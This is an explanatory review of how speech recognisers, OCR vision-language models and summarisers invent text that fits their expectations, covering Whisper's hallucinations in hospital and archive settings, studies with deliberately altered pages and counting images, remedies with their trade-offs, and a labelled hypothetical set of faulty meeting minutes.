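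The researchers sent the segments to OpenAI's Whisper service in April 2023 and again in May. Because invented text tended to change between runs while the real words stayed the same, they looked for segments where the two transcripts differed and contained more words than the human transcript, then checked these by hand. They confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. The true figure was probably higher, because this method misses inventions that were the same both times, as a stock phrase easily could be.

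One speaker said that somebody had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, and Whisper added a sentence about a blood-soaked stroller. After "Cinderella danced with the prince and...", it added "Thank you for watching!" Of the 312 transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something the researchers classed as harmful. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19%, and made-up names, relationships or illnesses in 13%. What the researchers call false authority, such as a presenter's sign-off or a website address, appeared in 8%. A made-up illness is harder to recognise as an error than a sign-off in the middle of an interview, because it could pass for something the speaker said.

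Inventions appeared in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. Koenecke and colleagues suggest that pauses explain the gap, since stretches without speech took up 41% of the aphasia recordings and 15% of the rest. Their statistical model only partly supports this. In the model, a 26-point difference in the share of audio without speech raises the odds of an invention by about 28%. Aphasia raises the odds by about 44% even when that share is the same, so something besides pauses probably contributes, although this second estimate is less certain.

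In December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, the researchers ran the 187 segments again. Whisper still invented text in twelve of them, nine from speakers with aphasia. Retesting only the segments that had failed overstates the improvement, because some would have passed by chance, but chance cannot explain most of it, since the same segments had failed in 83% of their spring runs. In a random sample of 250 segments from the full set, one produced a new invention.

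Koenecke and colleagues also ran the 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI. They found no comparable invented text and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. The test was too narrow to establish that, because they had chosen segments on which Whisper had failed, and another system might fail on different ones.

### Whisper in hospitals

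Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported in the Associated Press article *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* that, by October 2024, over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool from Nabla to transcribe and summarise consultations. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million medical visits. OpenAI had advised against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts" where errors could seriously affect outcomes.

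Nabla told the reporters that it knew about the invented text and was working to reduce it. It had adapted the model to medical language, and clinicians had to edit and approve each note. But the tool erased the original audio, so nobody could check a transcript against it.

The article's examples include an invented medicine, "hyperactivated antibiotics", but it gives no error rate for Nabla's tool and no case in which invented text harmed a patient. Schellmann also co-wrote *Careless Whisper*, so the two sources are not independent.

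Several people whom Burke and Schellmann interviewed reported much higher rates of invented text than 1.4%. A researcher studying public meetings found inventions in eight of every ten transcripts he inspected, and a developer found them in nearly all of 26,000. These figures are compatible with the 1.4% rate because they count whole transcripts rather than short segments. If 1.4% of ten-second segments contain an invention and each segment fails independently, the chance of at least one invention is 57% in a ten-minute recording and 99% in an hour-long one. This calculation uses the rate for early 2023, so it does not estimate how current medical tools perform.

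### Why published rates run from under 1% to nearly 100%

Barański and colleagues ran large-v3 on 301,317 sound files, after removing any that might contain speech, voices or music. It wrote words or numbers for 40.3% of them. The same texts often recurred, and 1,270 of them made up 67% of all the invented transcripts.

Clip length had a large effect on the rate. When the researchers cut or extended 200 of the sounds, the rate was 52.1% at one second, 11.6% at ten seconds and 62.3% at thirty. The same sound usually produced different text at different lengths, so the kind of sound does not determine the phrase.

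They also took 80 speech clips that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added other sounds before or after the speech. With one second of added sound, 0.3% of the transcripts contained a loop or a phrase from their list of common inventions. With 30 seconds, 44.5% did. One likely reason is that a recording longer than 30 seconds needs more than one window, and one of those windows may contain no speech.

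The result also depends on what researchers count. Zolkepli tested large-v3 on 42 clips of room tone, the faint background sound of an empty room. The model wrote words for 26 of them (61.9%) and a lone full stop for the other 16, so the rate rises to 100% if a full stop counts. With so few clips, each one changes the rate by 2.4 percentage points.

Three groups ran Whisper large-v3 on UrbanSound8K, a collection of 8,732 short clips of street noise, and got different rates of hallucinated text. Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, counted any output and found it on 99.97% of clips. Aparin and colleagues first applied the two-condition filter, which left text on 96.0%. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, discarded text whenever the no-speech score exceeded 0.6, which left text on 76.1%.

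The choice of recordings matters more than any of this. Zolkepli searched 8,000 clips from each of seven collections for loops and for words written where a voice detector found no speech. These failures appeared in 54.70% of clips from AudioSet, which consists of YouTube audio with heavy background noise, but in only 0.41% of clips from GigaSpeech, which comes from podcasts and YouTube. GigaSpeech leaves out the stretches without speech, where Whisper mostly fails. Developers who test a recogniser only on collections like this will conclude that invented words are rare.

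An automatic search also misses inventions that people notice. Zolkepli's search found failures in 0.39% of clips from Earnings-22, a collection of company conference calls. *HALAS* (2026), a dataset from the same research group as Barański and colleagues, has human annotations of recordings from those calls. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) reports that the annotators marked inventions in 858 of large-v3's 3,611 outputs, or 23.8%. Annotators can mark an invented phrase in the middle of real speech, which the search ignores. The annotated clips may also be harder than average. Zolkepli includes 3,607 annotated clips from these calls, probably the same set, in a pool of recordings that made a model fail.

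| Study | Recordings | What counts as an invention | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Street noise | Any output | 99.97% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | Street noise | Text left after the no-speech filter | 76.1% |
| Zolkepli | Room tone | Words | 61.9% |
| Barański and colleagues | Mixed non-speech sounds | Words or numbers | 40.3% |
| *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* | Conference calls | Text that people marked as invented | 23.8% |
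| Koenecke and colleagues | Interviews, 2023 service | Text confirmed by hand | 1.4% |
| Zolkepli | Podcasts and video cut to speech | Loops, or words where a detector found no speech | 0.41% |

The best way to predict how a product will perform for a user is to test it on unedited recordings like the user's own, including the pauses, with the product's safeguards running.

### Newer recognisers

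Later tests show that the problem extends beyond OpenAI's models. All seven recent recognisers in *HALAS* invented text on real speech, and the same small set of phrases kept appearing across models. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an Alibaba paper on whispered speech, tested several newer systems on 1,000 clips of noise or of speech too faint to make out. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR wrote text for 25.2% of them, and Fun-ASR for 29.3%. The researchers' own model, which estimates how unclear the audio is and passes that estimate to the decoder, wrote text for 4.5%. They trained it partly on pure noise and built the test set themselves, so its advantage may be smaller on other tests.

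General-purpose audio models fail in the same way. In one example from *HalluAudio* (2026), researchers asked models what the speaker says in a recording that contains only noise. One model answered "Thank you for watching!" and another "and subscribe for more videos!" Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "She asked if I had seen the movie." Only one of the listed models correctly reported white noise. The question implies that somebody is speaking, which probably made invented speech more likely, but a request for a transcript implies the same.

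Speech recognisers that do not use their own earlier output to predict the next word invent less text. Wang and colleagues ran an older type of model, called CTC, on the street noise. CTC assigns a piece of text or a blank to each slice of audio without using the text it has already produced. It produced text for 13.52% of the clips, compared with 99.97% for Whisper.

Expectation also contributes to words that people did say. Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, replaced the sound of a single word with silence and measured how far the probability of that word fell:

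$$\text{contribution} = \log p(w \mid \text{original audio}) - \log p(w \mid \text{audio with } w \text{ silenced})$$

They averaged this over the word's tokens, and counted the sound's contribution as low if removing it did not at least halve the probability. In six recognisers, including Whisper and Qwen3-ASR, the sound's contribution was low for 33% to 49% of the words the system had transcribed correctly. When the systems transcribed the edited audio from scratch, they still wrote 69% to 96% of those words, depending on the system and the recordings.

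Sailor and colleagues caution that this does not prove context alone produced the words, and neighbouring sounds can carry traces of the missing one. The share of words that barely depended on their own sound had no visible relation to accuracy. Granite Speech had the second-highest share and the lowest average word error rate of the six systems, at 5.2%. If a cough covers a predictable word, such a system will probably write the word anyway, and the transcript will not show that the word is inaudible in the recording.

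### Detecting speech first and filtering phrases afterwards

The simplest remedy is a voice detector, a separate program that removes stretches without speech before Whisper receives the audio. Barański and colleagues tested this on speech with other sounds before or after it. Without any processing, the word error rate was 104.8%, meaning there were more errors than words spoken. The Silero detector reduced it to 8.0%, while the older WebRTC detector reduced it only to 68.3%. Results also depend on the audio. Wang and colleagues report that Silero correctly classified only 61% of the clips in a collection of environmental sounds.

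A phrase filter works on the finished transcript, removing loops and any phrase on a list of common inventions. In the same test it reduced the error rate to 17.1%, or to 6.5% when combined with Silero. Barański and colleagues report that no inventions remained after filtering, but this is circular because they detected inventions with the same list. They had to leave "thank you", the most common invention, off the list because people often say it, so the filter does not remove it.

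Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala built their own list from one collection of sounds and tried it on others. On the street noise, it only reduced the rate from 76.1% to 75.4%. Their voice detector did much better, as the table below shows. The table averages results for large-v3 over three collections of non-speech sounds. It also shows each method's effect on real speech, measured on clear audiobook readings.

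| Method | Non-speech clips that still produce text | Word error rate on clear speech | Clear speech clips discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper with its no-speech filter | 47.2% | 4.1% | 0.04% |
| Voice detector first | 5.2% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Projection, on doubtful clips only | 4.1% | 6.2% | 2.9% |
| Projection, on every clip | 0.9% | 13.0% | 10.5% |

Projection is the method that Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala propose. They compared the decoder's internal states on non-speech clips that produced text with its states on clips that did not, and found the directions in which the two groups differed most. While Whisper runs, the software removes those directions from the state h:

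$$h' = h - \alpha\,(hB^{\top})B$$

The rows of B are the directions, and α = 1 removes them completely. Removing them raises the no-speech score, so the filter discards more text. Applying projection to every clip nearly eliminates inventions but discards about a tenth of the real speech. A voice detector leaves slightly more inventions than selective projection but does not harm clear speech, so it is the better choice on this evidence. However, the test uses audiobook readings, which are an easy case, and does not include the quiet or distant speakers a detector is most likely to cut out.

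### Changing the network

Wang and colleagues tried to find which parts of the decoder produce the invented words. The decoder has 32 layers, each with 20 self-attention heads, and they switched off the head with the same number in every layer, one number at a time. Switching off heads 1, 6 and 11 together reduced how often the model produced text from street noise from 99.97% to 24.10%, but raised the error rate on clear speech from 2.12% to 3.57%. Switching off only 1 and 11 worked less well than switching off 1 alone.

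They then retrained only those heads on 105 hours of non-speech audio paired with empty transcripts. The resulting model, Calm-Whisper, wrote text on 15.51% of the street-noise clips and had an error rate of 2.19% on clear speech. When they retrained the whole decoder on the same data, it wrote text on only 0.01% of the noise clips, but its error rate on speech reached 100%.

Aparin and colleagues intervened earlier, in the encoder. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents an internal state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They used a simple classifier to find the features that best predicted whether a non-speech clip would produce text. These features appear before the decoder starts producing text, so the decoder is not the only source of the fault.

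Shifting ten features in each of two layers reduced the hallucination rate on non-speech clips from 86.88% to 27.33%. However, the error rate on clear English speech rose from 2.1% to 3.7%, and the share of wrong characters on one set of Chinese recordings rose from 9% to 60%. Passing the encoder's states through the autoencoder damaged Chinese transcription even without any shifting, probably because the autoencoder had not been trained on Chinese speech.

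### Training on silence and on the same phrases spoken aloud

A model that never writes anything would score perfectly on every noise test. Zolkepli therefore also measured how often a model correctly transcribes a stock phrase that is actually in the audio. The test used 6,267 clips of synthetic speech in 83 languages, with phrases that Whisper is known to invent.

Of the five existing models that Zolkepli tested, a Malay version of turbo, trained partly on non-speech audio, wrote words on the fewest room-tone clips, 16.7% compared with 59.5% for turbo itself. But it recovered only 41.1% of the spoken phrases, compared with 68.0% for turbo, and it deleted the speech in 58.0% of clips that contained repetition. Zolkepli blames training on noise with nothing to balance it. Some of the loss may instead come from the model's specialisation in Malay, since it did badly in most other languages.

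Zolkepli's own experiment is better evidence. Zolkepli trained large-v3 in 33 configurations, each with and without 22,845 synthetic clips of the stock phrases spoken aloud. All the runs included noise and music paired with empty transcripts. Adding the spoken phrases improved recovery in 32 of the 33 pairs, and in 31 it reduced the number of words the model produced on real voice-free recordings.

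The model that Zolkepli rates best comes from one of the two pairs in which the spoken phrases made the model less quiet:

| Model | Words on voice-free recordings | Spoken phrases recovered | English word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-v3 | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% |
| Retrained without spoken phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% |
| Retrained with spoken phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% |

On the room-tone clips, the preferred model reduced the rate from 61.9% to 2.4%, or one clip in 42. The voice-free recordings are a harder test because Zolkepli collected them largely by looking for clips on which Whisper wrote words. Among the models that kept the English error rate at or below 4.0%, even the one that did this least often wrote words on 61.1% of these recordings. Retraining on this scale therefore does not replace a voice detector. The retraining also made every model worse than large-v3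 on a test of 58 languages.

The experiment does not show why the spoken phrases help. With them, the share of training clips with empty transcripts fell from 77% to 47%, and any added speech might have had some of the same benefit. A third set of runs with different sentences would have tested this. The spoken phrases in training and testing came from the same speech generators, so recovery may be lower with real voices.

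### What other models learn from Whisper's transcripts

Developers often build a new recogniser by distillation, which means training it on transcripts that an existing model has produced. Distil-Whisper and the Japanese Kotoba-Whisper were trained on Whisper's transcripts. So were Nvidia's Canary-1B-v2 and Parakeet, through Granary, a collection of transcripts in 25 languages. The developers filter out transcripts that look wrong, including those that contain phrases models are known to invent.

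Zolkepli argues that this filtering cleans the data but doesn't fix the fault. When Whisper transcribes a clip of music as "thank you for watching", the filter deletes both the clip and the transcript. The useful training example would have been the same clip with an empty transcript. Deleting it adds to the shortage of silence in the speech collections that such models learn from.

The argument is plausible, but Zolkepli did not run any of these distilled models on the noise tests. Some evidence also suggests that models don't simply inherit the problem. Wang and colleagues cite Distil-Whisper's developers, who found that it hallucinates less than the original on long recordings, and Canary's developers added non-speech audio to its training to reduce hallucination. But filters are least effective against invented text that reads like ordinary speech. If Whisper adds a believable sentence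 to the transcript of a real conversation and the filter misses it, the next model trains on that sentence as if it were correct.

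## Scanned pages and images read as what the model expects

Organisations that hold paper records turn scans into searchable text with optical character recognition (OCR). Older OCR software identifies letters from their shapes. Many organisations are replacing it with vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. These models often make fewer errors, but they sometimes replace a clearly printed word with one that fits the sentence better.

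### How the two kinds of software read a page

An older program such as Tesseract or Kraken first finds the lines of text. A network then moves along each line and assigns a character or a blank to each narrow slice, much as a CTC speech recogniser does with audio. The width of the line limits how much text the program can produce. If the print is smudged, "problem" might become "prohlern".

A vision-language model cuts the image into patches, and an encoder turns them into lists of numbers called visual tokens. The language model receives these with an instruction such as "extract all text" and writes the transcript one token at a time. Its prior affects the transcript in the same way as Whisper's. A common word is often a single, probable token, while a misspelling takes several improbable ones. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, by Amazon researchers Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), gives the example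 of the typo "prbolem", which a model will often transcribe as "problem".

A spell-checker catches "prohlern" but not a wrong word that is spelled correctly. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud et al., 2026) measured how often misread words in scans of old books became other real words. In Ancient Greek, this was true of 27.2% of the words misread by five vision-language models, compared with 17.1% for Kraken and 21.2% for Tesseract, which are conventional OCR programs. In Arabic, the figures were 44.5%, 21.9% and 34.3%. Most misread words were still non-words with both kinds of software, so the difference is one of degree.

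### Pages printed with deliberate errors

Reading and guessing usually produce the same text when a page is spelled correctly, so ordinary OCR tests cannot distinguish them. Researchers therefore alter the text, turn it into a sharp image that gives the model all the evidence it needs, and score the output against the altered version. If the page shows "sdanartd" and the model writes "standard", that counts as an error.

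Lee and colleagues built 1,455 single-page documents from web text in English, Chinese and Korean. They changed about 5% of the characters on each page by shuffling the letters inside a word or by replacing letters with random or similar-looking ones ("stsndord"). They ran 15 systems on the altered and unaltered pages, without telling the general-purpose models to expect errors. The table shows results for some of the systems on English pages with shuffled letters.

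| System | Type | Rise in word error rate (points) | Errors on shuffled words that restored the original | Errors per 100 words, unaltered page | Errors per 100 untouched words, altered page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| docTR | Older OCR | 0.12 | 0% | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Tesseract | Older OCR | 0.17 | 0% | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | General model | 0.13 | 0% | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | OCR-trained model | 0.61 | 16.2% | 0.37 | 0.93 |
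| GPT-5.4-mini | General model | 1.94 | 24.0% | 0.73 | 2.45 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General model | 3.31 | 31.3% | 0.40 | 2.93 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | OCR-trained model | 3.42 | 58.6% | 0.42 | 3.76 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | General model | 6.90 | 46.4% | 1.34 | 7.89 |

The older programs never restored an original word, while most of the vision-language models did. The percentages in the fourth column are shares of the errors, although the paper describes them as shares of all the shuffled words. olmOCR got 4.8% of the shuffled words wrong, so it restored roughly 3% of them. Even InternVL, the least accurate system here, copied about 90% of the shuffled words exactly as printed.

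Most of the added errors fell on unaltered words. An average English page had 599 words, about 44 of them shuffled. At the rates in the table, Qwen3-VL would get about 2 of the shuffled words and 16 of the other 555 wrong. On a clean page, it would get about 2 of those 555 wrong. Lee and colleagues suspect that the same mechanism causes both kinds of error, because models that restored more words tended to make more errors elsewhere, but they did not test this. A model's accuracy on clean pages does not predict how much shuffling some words increases its errors on the rest. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-4B both had an error rate of 0.35% on clean pages, but on pages with shuffled words, their error rates on the unaltered words were 0.41% and 2.18%.

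The older programs do not always have an advantage over vision-language models on altered text. Gemini transcribed misspelled text as literally as they did, and altering the text on Chinese pages did not raise Qwen3-VL's error rate. On unaltered text, the older programs can be much less accurate. Tesseract's word error rate on unaltered Korean pages was 40.1%, compared with 4.0% for the best vision-language model.

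### Why the model restores some words and copies others

In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues highlighted one altered word on each of 500 pages and asked Qwen3-VL to read it. The model gave the original word in 4.9% of cases when they had shuffled the letters and in 6.0% when they had used similar-looking letters. It never did so when they had used random letters, which leave no familiar word to restore. It restored up to 10% of shuffled words with four to six letters and none with eight or more.

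In some early and late layers, the model gave a shuffled word about twice as much attention as the correctly spelled one, so it did not overlook the altered words. Nearly all the words it restored were among the quarter of cases in which its internal state at the last layer was closest to the state for the correct spelling. Lee and colleagues conclude that this similarity determines whether the model rewrites a word, but their evidence is too weak to show that. The last layer largely reflects the word the model is about to write, so two states that lead to the same word should be similar whatever the cause.

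A model relies more on context when it gets less visual detail. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, tested DeepSeek-OCR, which compresses a page into a small number of visual tokens. When they printed "it won't all be eepetadr here", with "repeated" shuffled, the model wrote "I won't be all expected here." They also printed pages of random letters and compared the share of text the model got right:

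| Mode | Ordinary text | Random letters |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny (fewest visual tokens) | 88.0% | 19.8% |
| Small | 95.2% | 42.1% |
| Base | 97.9% | 61.7% |

PaddleOCR-v5, an older type of system, lost only 4.9 points on random letters. Liang and colleagues therefore argue that DeepSeek-OCR gets most of its accuracy in compressed modes by guessing. But DeepSeek-OCR may also be worse at writing strings of letters unlike any in its training, even when it recognizes the letters correctly, so its own drop may overstate how much of an ordinary page it guesses.

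*MonkeyOCRv2* (2026) reports that the gap between accuracy on coherent text and on text with shuffled characters widens as image resolution falls. Training the encoder to reconstruct the image narrowed the gap. Strengthening a model's language ability can have the opposite effect. In *LinguDistill* (2026), researchers restored language ability that a model had lost when it learned to process images. The model then read 39 of 50 non-word strings correctly, down from 46, while its score on decorative lettering rose by one point.

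### Old books in Greek and Arabic

Karamolegkou and colleagues compared five vision-language models with the OCR programs Kraken and Tesseract on 90 scanned pages of Ancient Greek and 3,197 lines of printed Arabic. They measured the character error rate, which is like the word error rate but counts characters. Kraken, which had been trained on similar books, had the lowest median rate in Arabic (3.1%) and tied for the lowest in Greek (4.1%). Tesseract, which had no such training, did worse than most of the vision-language models. Suitable training data therefore mattered more for accuracy than the type of software.

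Only the vision-language models got stuck repeating a word, inserted formatting code or wrote Latin letters in the middle of Arabic. These failures were rare but could fill a page with text that was not there.

The researchers also printed new pages with altered text. Changing the word order had little effect, but mixing up all the letters raised the vision-language models' character error rate by 13 to 42 percentage points in Greek and 11 to 26 in Arabic. The older programs' rates rose by 3 to 6 points in both languages, so even they had probably learned something about which letters usually go together.

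To find out how far each wrong word depended on the page, they ran three of the models with and without the image and compared the probability of each token:

$$\text{gain}(y_t) = \log \frac{p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x, q)}{p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, q)}$$

Here y<sub>t</sub> is the token, x is the page image and q is the instruction. Both runs included the text the model had already written. When olmOCR replaced a Greek word with a different one, the median gain was 0.17, so the image made the wrong token only about 1.2 times as probable, as one would expect from prior override. For Qwen3-VL-8B the median was 1.97, so the image made the wrong token about 7 times as probable, which means something on the page had prompted it. A reader would see the same kind of mistake in both transcripts.

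### Invented names in a dictatorship's files

The Berrutti Archive holds over three million microfilmed pages, mostly from the Uruguayan military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Historians and human rights investigators use such files to identify victims and establish what the state did to them. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) ran 17 OCR systems on 175 of the archive's pages. They told the systems that accepted free-text instructions to keep the original spelling, not to invent missing text, and to write "[ilegible]" for anything unreadable.

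| System | Type | Median character error rate | Mean character error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, with reasoning | General model | 1.72% | 11.17% |
| Gemma 4 | General model | 3.27% | 10.06% |
| Surya-OCR | OCR-trained model | 4.00% | 8.87% |
| docTR | Older OCR | 5.74% | 10.23% |
| Tesseract | Older OCR | 11.86% | 20.92% |

Qwen's median error was far lower than that of the older programs. Its mean error was much higher than its median because it failed badly on a few pages, skipping large parts or repeating the same characters, and docTR had a slightly lower mean. An archive that reports only the median would miss these failures, although a transcript that stops halfway or repeats itself is fairly easy to notice.

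The researchers also found errors that are much harder to notice. In lists of names, models added people who were not on the page, even where the print was clear. They also replaced the names of people and countries with other names, mostly in legible text. When several models transcribed a patch with no readable text, most wrote plausible words instead of "[ilegible]". The words differed between models, so they probably came from the models' priors. Some models also corrected spelling mistakes, but not consistently. Qwen corrected "avejas" (a misspelling of the Spanish for "bees") but left "permamentes" unchanged. Gardella and colleagues give examples of these errors but did not count them, so their frequency across the archive is unknown.

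Such errors barely change the character error rate, just as a wrong drug name barely changes the word error rate. On a 2,000-character page, changing "Chile" to "China" alters two characters and adds 0.1 percentage points to the rate, while an invented 15-character name adds 0.75. A rate of 1.7% on that page means 34 wrong characters, which could be 34 missing accents, or two invented names and two wrong countries. Gardella and colleagues propose marking the names, dates and identifiers on each test page and scoring them separately.

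Most people search an archive's text before they look at any scans. A researcher who finds a name that a model added can open the scan and see that it is not there. But if the model replaced a name, a search for the original name does not return the page, so a researcher looking for that person has no reason to open the scan.

### Blurred and covered fields

Forms, receipts and invoices often have a stamp, a fold or glare over the field that matters. *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of 400 questions about identity cards, receipts and similar documents, with part of the answer deliberately blurred or covered. A model should copy the clear characters, include damaged ones that a person could still make out, and leave out any that are unreadable.

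Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged only 35.0% and GPT-4o 30.2%, scored on how closely their output matched the correct characters. He and colleagues then trained a small version of Qwen2.5-VL on damaged text, rewarding it for reading each character correctly and leaving out the unreadable ones. It scored 58.1%, and its results on ordinary documents hardly changed.

These scores are a poor measure of how often models invent text. GPT-4o scored 22.8% on the clear characters, implausibly low for a model that reads ordinary documents well, so the test probably also penalises answers in an unexpected format. The trained model's training data used the required format and included some material from one of the test's sources. The results for two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL are identical to the second decimal place, which looks like a copying error. Still, the experiment suggests that training can teach a model to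 leave gaps.

### Counting legs

When a model misreads text on a page, it is not certain that its prior caused the error, because the model may be bad at reading strange words. Counting the parts of a familiar object is a cleaner test, because nearly everyone can count to five and the model's prior predicts which wrong answer it will give.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, used an image generator to add one leg to each of 91 animals, producing three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. Five leading models of early 2025 counted the legs correctly 2.12% of the time. They answered every question about a set of unaltered images correctly. Across the full test, which also covered logos, flags, board games, optical illusions and patterned grids, the models averaged 17.05% accuracy, and 75.7% of their answers were the ones that common knowledge would suggest.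 Some of the images were also hard for people, who scored between about 45% and 96% under time limits.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by keeping most counts small and testing people on the same images. Each of its 554 pairs of pictures has an ordinary version and one with the number of a single part changed, such as a rabbit with four ears. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but these figures come from majority votes of 25 people per picture, so a typical individual would probably score somewhat lower.

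On altered pictures, 77% of the models' errors gave the usual number, whereas errors from poor counting alone would vary. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was a poor guide to accuracy on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but only 47.5% on altered ones. The models also gave the usual number much more often when a part was missing (64% to 67% of the time) than when there was an extra one (22% to 36%). A form with an empty box or a missing signature may carry the same risk, but neither study tested documents.

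Both groups then looked for where the evidence was lost. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the model's image-processing component, and it got the number of legs right 95.26% of the time. The information had therefore reached the model, although a classifier trained for this one task may find patterns that the language model cannot easily use. They must have run this test on open models, because the five main ones do not expose their internal states.

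Alzahrani and colleagues measured attention to the parts the models had to count. In Qwen3-VL-8B, those parts received 35.2% more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong. In Gemma-3-4B, the difference was 19.6%. They also tried several ways of making the models rely more on the picture:

| Change | Models tested | Gain in accuracy on altered pictures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Blur everything except the parts to count | 16 | 4.3 |
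| Warn that counts may be unrealistic | 16 | 4.3 |
| Let the model reason before answering | 4 | 3.8 |
| Increase attention to the parts to count | 14 | 3.3 |

The last result is the most direct evidence that models underuse what they receive, because the change being tested added no information. It is also a best case, since the researchers marked the relevant parts by hand and kept the settings that worked best for each model. Even so, none of the four changes closed more than about a tenth of the gap between models and people. Underused evidence therefore causes some of the errors, but these experiments do not show that it explains most of them.

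### Remedies and their side effects

The simplest remedy for documents is to tell the model to copy the text exactly. When Lee and colleagues warned Qwen3-VL about typing errors and told it not to correct them, its word error rate fell from 2.33% to 1.73% on pages with shuffled words but rose from 0.29% to 0.66% on clean pages. The instruction is therefore only worth using on documents with many irregular spellings. Zolkepli found a similar trade-off when retraining Whisper to stay silent. The models in the Uruguayan study invented text despite the same kind of instruction.

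Karamolegkou and colleagues tried several methods that need no retraining. One of them, M3ID, adapts context-aware decoding to images, with the page in place of the passage. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the median character error rate of two Qwen3-VL models with M3ID and three other methods. A minus sign means fewer errors.

| Method | Greek, 2B | Greek, 8B | Arabic, 2B | Arabic, 8B |
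|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3ID: subtract a run without the page | −1.06 | −1.73 | +7.76 | +2.91 |
| VCD: subtract a run with a noisy page | +0.25 | +0.13 | −2.95 | −0.50 |
| Allow only letters of the right script | +74.7 | +62.1 | +0.09 | +0.11 |
| Have a language model correct the text | −0.28 | −0.02 | +0.87 | +2.38 |

No method helped in both languages, so an archive would have to test each one on its own pages. The last method is risky even where it lowers the error rate, because the correcting model has no access to the page. It can only replace unlikely text with more likely text, the same substitution that caused many of the errors.

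Product codes and account numbers call for a different approach, because their context gives little help in predicting the next character. Lee and colleagues compared two ways of extracting ten-character product codes from 150 real product-compliance documents. In one, models received the page images and returned the codes directly. In the other, OCR software transcribed the pages and Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked out the codes from the text. The median F1, a score that falls when a system misses codes or returns wrong ones, was 93.5% for the two-step systems and 68.6% for the direct ones.

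That comparison is tilted towards the two-step systems, because the direct models were all small and ran without Claude. The OCR software in the two best systems was also a vision-language model trained for OCR, so the result does not support going back to older programs. It does show that a business can extract codes reliably with a suitable combination, and that the choice matters a great deal, since the direct models ranged from 35.3% to 93.8%.

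Another option is to hold back doubtful readings for a person to check. A model's own confidence is a poor guide to which readings are doubtful, because it can be high for invented text. *Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR* (2026) instead makes controlled changes to the image and accepts or withholds the reading based on how the model responds. Comparing the output of different models might also expose invented text, since the models in the Uruguayan study filled the same unreadable patch with different words. It would miss errors that several models share, such as correcting the same misspelling.

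## Summaries and meeting minutes that add what was not said

Minutes paraphrase a meeting, so nobody can check them against a recording line by line, as they could a transcript. The writer has to decide what mattered, combine scattered remarks and reword them, and each of these steps gives a model's prior more opportunity to influence the text than transcription does.

### Why a summary leaves more room for expectation

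Minutes are much shorter than the meetings they describe. Shinde, Besacier and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge*, used project meetings whose transcripts averaged about 6,550 words and whose human-written minutes averaged about 430. Cutting 15 words to one gives the writer a lot of choice about what to include. Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE*, explain that these choices are hard because the important content is spread over many people's remarks, a remark can depend on something said much earlier, and readers differ in what they need to know.

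Many summaries can fit the same meeting about equally well, so which one the model writes depends on its prior. If the discussion ended vaguely, "the team discussed the proposal" and "the team agreed the proposal" may both seem to fit, and the model will tend to write whichever is more common in minutes.

A summariser also has to infer. If the chair asks "Friday?" and a colleague answers "fine", the minutes should record a Friday deadline, although nobody stated one in full. A rule against all inference would be too strict. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge apply such a rule to 40 answers that people had marked as faithful, drawn from several passages. The judge rejected 21 or 22, depending on the run. Telling a fair inference from an invention is partly a matter of judgement, which makes inventions easier to miss.

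### An invented meeting and a faulty minute

In a hypothetical meeting, three council officers, Amira, Ben and Chloe, discuss opening libraries in the evening. Ben reports that a trial at one branch drew about 40 visitors a night, though it ran for only two weeks in June. Amira says, "Maybe we could try it at the other branches in the autumn." Chloe is worried about staff working alone after dark and thinks somebody should ask the union. Ben offers to send round the trial figures, and Amira closes by saying they will come back to it next month.

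A summariser then produces six lines of minutes. One line, "Ben will circulate the trial figures", is right. The table shows the other five and one thing the minutes leave out.

| Line in the minute | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| "Evening opening attracts 40 visitors a night." | Ben gave a rough figure for one branch over two weeks | Finding generalised beyond the source |
| "The team agreed to extend evening opening to all branches in the autumn." | Amira suggested trying it | Suggestion turned into a decision |
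| "Ben will consult the union." | Chloe thought somebody should, and nobody took it on | Action item given to the wrong person |
| "Evening opening will help residents who work during the day." | Nobody mentioned this | Background knowledge inserted as if stated |
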